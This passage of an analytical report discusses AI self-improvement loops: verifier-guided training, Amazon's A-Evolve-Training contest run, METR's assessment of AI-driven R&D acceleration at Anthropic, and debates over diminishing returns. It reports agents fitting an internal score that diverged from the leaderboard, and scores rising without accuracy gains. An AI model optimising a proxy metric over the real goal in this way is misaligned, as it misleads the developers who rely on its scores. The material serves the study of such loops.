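The 30% figure is the improvement in the generator's first-attempt accuracy, with no verifier present, after further training with the verifier's comments. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key (RLVR) had already stopped improving this generator. On hard problems, the new training raised first-attempt accuracy from 36.7% to 47.7%, a gain of 11 percentage points, or 30% of the starting figure. The model could therefore still learn from those problems after RLVR had plateaued.

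A trained verifier helps partly because its verdicts are more reliable. With an untrained verifier, scores kept rising each round but accuracy did not improve. At the same acceptance rate, answers accepted by the trained verifier were three to five times as likely to be correct. The verifier's comments also help, so an oracle that gives only a yes or a no misses some of the possible improvement. When Wu and Raghunathan supplied true verdicts throughout, an untrained verifier's comments raised accuracy on hard problems by 5.2 points compared with only stating that the solution was wrong, and the trained verifier's comments added another 3.2.

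Revision also did more than pick out the model's existing best answers. For the original generator and the one trained with feedback, it beat choosing among independent samples when both methods had the same number of attempts. It did worse for the generator trained only on first attempts, which had never practised using comments. Pass@k generally rose during the first ten rounds, but at large $k$ it later peaked and declined, so in this loop too, more rounds eventually reduce variety.

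The method is still far from producing a verifier that can supervise an open-ended loop. People had to supply reference solutions and answer keys, and the maths tests used about 150 problems per difficulty level. The verifier also stayed fixed while the generator trained. Wu and Raghunathan suggest training the two in turn, so that a better generator produces mistakes that are harder to spot and the next verifier learns from them. But they ran only one iteration of generator training, so it is unclear whether the verifier would keep up with the generator.

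### When an internal score comes apart from a public leaderboard

A-Evolve-Training, a system from Amazon, detected that its internal score had become misleading because it could compare that score with an independent one. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's entry in a public NVIDIA contest, in which participants improve the same 30-billion-parameter model at logic puzzles.

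In each round, eight identical agents started from the same human-checked training code. One repeated the baseline to measure random variation, and the others each tried a different change, such as a new mixture of data. Another agent summarised the results and looked up the contest leaderboard. A meta agent then rewrote the instructions for the next round. The code and weights started afresh each round, so progress accumulated only in the instructions.

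| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

In the third round, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's apparent weakness. Accuracy on those puzzles, which had long peaked at about 0.65, rose to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. Giving these puzzles less weight lowered their internal score but did not hurt the leaderboard score. The meta agent then asked for changes that might lower the internal score while raising the leaderboard score, including a better balance between puzzle types.

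The system revised what counted as evidence, which is why Shi and colleagues regard this as discovery, but people had already written the most important part of that revision into its rules. The meta agent had fixed instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to use the gap between the two scores to judge how far to trust the internal one. It worked out for itself which changes to try next.

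Without the leaderboard, a loop would have chosen the third round's model over the fourth's. That model would have scored only 0.01 worse in this case, but the loop would also have kept raising the equation score with little benefit.

The final model came eighth among about 4,000 entries, scoring just below the best human submission's 0.87. This is impressive for a system working unaided, but the leaderboard both guided the search and measured its success, so the agents could have fitted its peculiarities as they had fitted the internal score's. The result also comes from a single run, and the last gains were small enough that random variation might explain some of them. The team ran the same system on models of 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results for comparison.

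### Acceleration at Anthropic

AI laboratories use their current models to help build the next ones. This is a looser kind of self-improvement loop, which also involves people, experiments and a great deal of computing power. Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe the practice only through what laboratories publish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got a closer view when it spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing its staff.

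The central measure is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have risen on the company's version of this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is also about twice the earlier pace, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

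METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stresses that this share is uncertain. If this means 80% of the increase in speed, Anthropic's models would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before even without the use of AI.

The public cannot check most of this. According to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that removing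 them makes METR's work harder to check.

The estimate also relies on models that Anthropic has not released. An earlier figure of 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR included them. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that capability jumped once, with no lasting change of pace.

Self-reported estimates are much larger. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. People may also count work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI.

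Most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant. METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more, but McCandlish reads its report as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. The assessment is therefore strong evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but weak evidence about what a closed loop could do.

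Chan and Huamani write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the estimate could be too high because the acceleration may be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may be slower, which would fit the research agents that handled engineering well but kept to poor strategies. The comparison may also overstate the past year's acceleration if progress in the preceding period was unusually slow.

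The choice of baseline matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026), while Anthropic has said only that it may meet the threshold imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July. Cotra works at METR but took no part in that review.

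METR's other tests have their own measurement problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### Arguments for diminishing returns

A doubling of pace could be the start of a longer acceleration or most of the speedup AI assistance can provide. Nathan Lambert and Ramez Naam have both argued for diminishing returns. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. METR's finding does not directly contradict this, because its index consists largely of tasks that are easy to check. Models could be improving quickly on those tasks but only a little on research whose quality takes months to judge.

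A simple calculation shows how returns can diminish even when the models themselves keep getting better. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor of $s$ and leaves the rest unchanged, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster, the overall pace would double. Even if it did that 55% instantly, the overall speed-up would be only 2.2-fold. Further acceleration would depend on AI taking on some of the remaining 45%, such as choosing research directions or reducing the wait for large experiments. These shares are invented, but they show that a large self-reported gain is compatible with a modest gain for the company.

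Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replies that the evidence already rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks. He divides the feedback loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The recent doubling makes him think the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, and suggests that extra labour can speed up research without a matching acceleration in computing power.

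He is more cautious about later progress, which a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow. He had always considered this the most plausible version of the bottleneck argument. Some better algorithms may also emerge only at larger scales of training. If so, research on a fixed supply of computing power would slow even with unlimited AI labour.

The strength of the whole loop determines whether it fades or accelerates. Suppose that, with computing power held constant, each unit of improvement makes another $g$ units possible. When $g$ is below 1, an initial improvement of one unit eventually produces

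$$1+g+g^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-g}$$

The total is 2 units if $g$ is 0.5 and 10 if $g$ is 0.9. If $g$ is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A loop can therefore build on its own improvements and still stall, and a modest change in one stage can greatly change where it stalls.

METR's doubling is not enough to infer $g$. METR ruled out a faster increase in training compute as the cause, but people, data and computing power all remained part of the process. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so neither side can settle the argument from the published report.

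### How much outside signal is enough

How much outside signal a loop needs depends on what the signal is for. Zenil's theorem about a fading share of outside data doesn't give a practical amount. Detecting a collapse can take very little. Shafayat and colleagues found a good stopping point with about 174 labelled problems. At an accuracy near 50%, a random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to catch a model that has begun to answer 1 to everything. Measuring accuracy to within 2 points takes about 2,400 problems.

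A labelled set becomes unreliable faster when it is used to choose among candidates than when it is used to watch for a collapse. Suppose a loop tests 32 equally good models on the same 174 problems, and their results vary independently. The highest-scoring model will appear nearly 8 points better than it is. In a real loop, candidates tend to succeed and fail on the same problems, which reduces this error, but repeated selection still favours models that suit that set. A developer who uses one set to choose models therefore needs another to check whether the choices worked.

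For training itself, Wu and Raghunathan's comparison measures what reference solutions add to an answer key. The table sets the first-attempt scores given earlier beside the scores after revision, averaged over both levels of difficulty, in per cent. The version with the generator's own comments used no reference solutions:

| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|
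| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7 | 30.4 |
| With the generator's own comments | 29.8 | 39.4 |
| With the trained verifier's comments | 31.2 | 43.3 |

The generator's own comments produced about 80% of the gain on first attempts and 70% of the gain after revision. An answer key alone therefore provided most of the gain, and reference solutions mattered more when the model had many chances to revise. All three versions had correct answers for every training problem, so the experiment does not show how few labelled problems would have been enough. Testing that would require runs with different numbers of labels, continued for many rounds, and a separate set of problems to measure when each run stops improving.
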